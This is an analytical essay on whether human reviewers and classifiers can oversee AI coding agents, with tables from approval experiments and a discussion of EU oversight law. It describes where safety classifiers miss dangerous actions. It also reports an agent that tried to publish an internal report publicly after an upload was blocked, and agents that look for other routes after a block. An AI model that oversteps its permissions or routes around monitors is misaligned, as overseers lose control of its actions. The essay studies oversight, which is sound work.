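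The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved all of an agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. The study behind that report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), puts the share at over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption can come too late for an action that can't be undone, and the figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

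The pressure to automate approvals will grow as people run more agents. An engineer with ten agents that each make 30 requests an hour has 12 seconds to review each request if they do nothing else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such systems can fail, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

### What reviewers caught

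Anthropic also ran an experiment on how well people review these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one harmless prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. It then gave the same commands to the classifier that now checks Claude Code's actions by default.

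| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89% and missed 116. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have reduced the misses by only 6, compared with about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. The correlation between their misses is small, about 0.09, but it removes more than half of the little protection the testers could have added.

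This experiment also comes closest to measuring how reviewers of agents tire. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. As in Fysh's face-matching experiment, the decline could reflect learning instead of fatigue.

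Whatever its cause, the decline is the smaller part of the problem. By the condition in the previous section, a filter that kept every reviewer as alert as at the start would have to send them at least 80% of the dangerous commands (0.136 / 0.17) to match full review. Even a perfect filter would raise the share caught only from 13.6% to 17%. More than four in five testers approved the dangerous command while they were still fresh, so reducing their workload would have helped little unless it also changed how they read the prompts.

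Developers reviewing their own projects would probably do better. The testers had no code to lose, and some may have assumed that a research company wouldn't let them do damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. But low stakes are unlikely to fully explain such a low rate on clearly dangerous commands, and the result should worry any organisation that counts a click on "approve" as a safety check.

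### Sandboxes and classifiers

A developer can reduce permission prompts without judging individual actions by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. The agent can work freely within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and work that needs wider network access can't be done inside it.

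Claude Code uses several layers of checks for actions that a sandbox can't contain. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and most edits within the project, which the user can reverse. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations first so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. The classifier runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged.

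| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could be between roughly 8% and 30%.

A company could instead send the actions that the quick check flags to a person. The person would see about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions and 93% of the dangerous ones. To match the automatic second check, they would have to recognise 89% of the dangerous actions they saw (0.83 / 0.934). The testers fell far short of this, although someone who knew that every prompt had already been flagged would surely look harder.

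Unlike any classifier, users know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's history. A short, specific question at that point about whether the request covered the overwrite would probably be more useful than dozens of routine prompts.

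Claude Code sometimes asks the user what to do after its classifier blocks an action. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user how to proceed. More often, the agent looks for a safer route by itself after a block. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That rule can stop an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but it doesn't prevent a single dangerous action that the classifier allows. The classifier has therefore replaced the human supervisor for most actions, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

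Evidence from real use favours the classifier but is weak. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A language model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The flagging could also distort the comparison, because picking up more minor incidents in one mode would lower that mode's share of serious ones without making it safer.

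The classifier's performance also depends heavily on the test cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so memorisation doesn't fully explain the improvement. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, where 81% of the risky actions got through, many of them file edits that the classifier never checks.

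### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two equally accurate AI systems can need very different amounts of human review, depending on whether their errors are concentrated among the cases where their confidence is lowest. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. A reviewer starts with each system's lowest-confidence cases.

| Cases reviewed | System A's errors among them | System B's errors among them |
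|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 35 |
| 200 | 80 | 55 |
| 400 | 92 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

An organisation that can tolerate 20 remaining errors has to correct 80. If the reviewer corrects every error they see, system A needs 200 reviews and system B needs 400. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would see no difference, but system B would take twice as much staff time.

The reviewer's reliability matters even more. If they correct only 85% of the errors they see, 95 errors have to reach them, and system A needs more than 400 reviews. If they correct fewer than 80%, no amount of review is enough. The extra cases may also tire the reviewer, who then corrects a smaller share of errors and has to review still more cases. An organisation therefore has to measure how well reviewers handle their cases before it can decide how many to send them.

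### What the rules ask of overseers

European law now asks for some of these abilities by name. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Their makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
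- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under the Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) extends this objection to policies that require human oversight in general. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world, including an early draft of the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues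 that all of them assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. Police in London, for example, overestimated how often a facial recognition system's matches were correct by a factor of three. American judges often overrule algorithms, but their changes typically make outcomes worse, such as when they detain people whom the algorithm would release.

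Green also objects that such rules, by treating a human reviewer as a safeguard, let an agency adopt a bad algorithm and blame the reviewer when it fails. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to win public approval.

The Swedish trial partly counters Green's argument, because people and AI together did better than people alone. But it also supports his main demand, since the researchers tested the arrangement before recommending it. Radiologists also have advantages that many overseers lack. They are specialists, and biopsies eventually show whether they were right about the women they recalled. A welfare officer who accepts a wrong refusal may never learn of the mistake. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from government, where child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,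 overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The European Data Protection Supervisor shares much of Green's scepticism but tries to improve human oversight instead of giving it a smaller role. It recommends enough time for each review, training on examples of the system's failures, and regular outside audits of how far staff depend on the system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the 97% figure for permission prompts, this is a reason to investigate but doesn't show whether the reviewers were thinking. Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. Staff at Polish job centres could formally overrule a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it, a problem that selecting fewer cases for review would not have fixed.

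### Whether the rules allow selective oversight

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. This seems to allow a filter, provided the overseers can still notice problems in the system as a whole. A filter that hid all routine cases might make that impossible, so random audits would help with compliance as well as safety. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

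The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing. If a lender's program rejects clear cases by itself and sends only the doubtful ones to staff, the applicants it rejects have received a solely automated refusal. The lender would need one of the law's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and would generally have to let those applicants ask for a human review. Green points out that this leaves the burden of seeking a review on people who have already been harmed and may not know that they can complain. The Canadian directive he examined goes further by requiring a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, so a program can't decide even the clear ones alone.

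EDPS accepts that agencies with very large caseloads may review only a sample. It says they should choose cases that represent every affected group, review more often where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and use what they find to correct the system. It also notes that a sample is usually reviewed after the decisions have taken effect. If 2% of an agency's 10,000 refusals are wrong and it checks 5% of them at random, reviewers will see only about 10 of the 200 mistakes. The agency can learn from those 10 that something is wrong with the system, but the other 190 people will get their money only if the agency goes back and looks for them.
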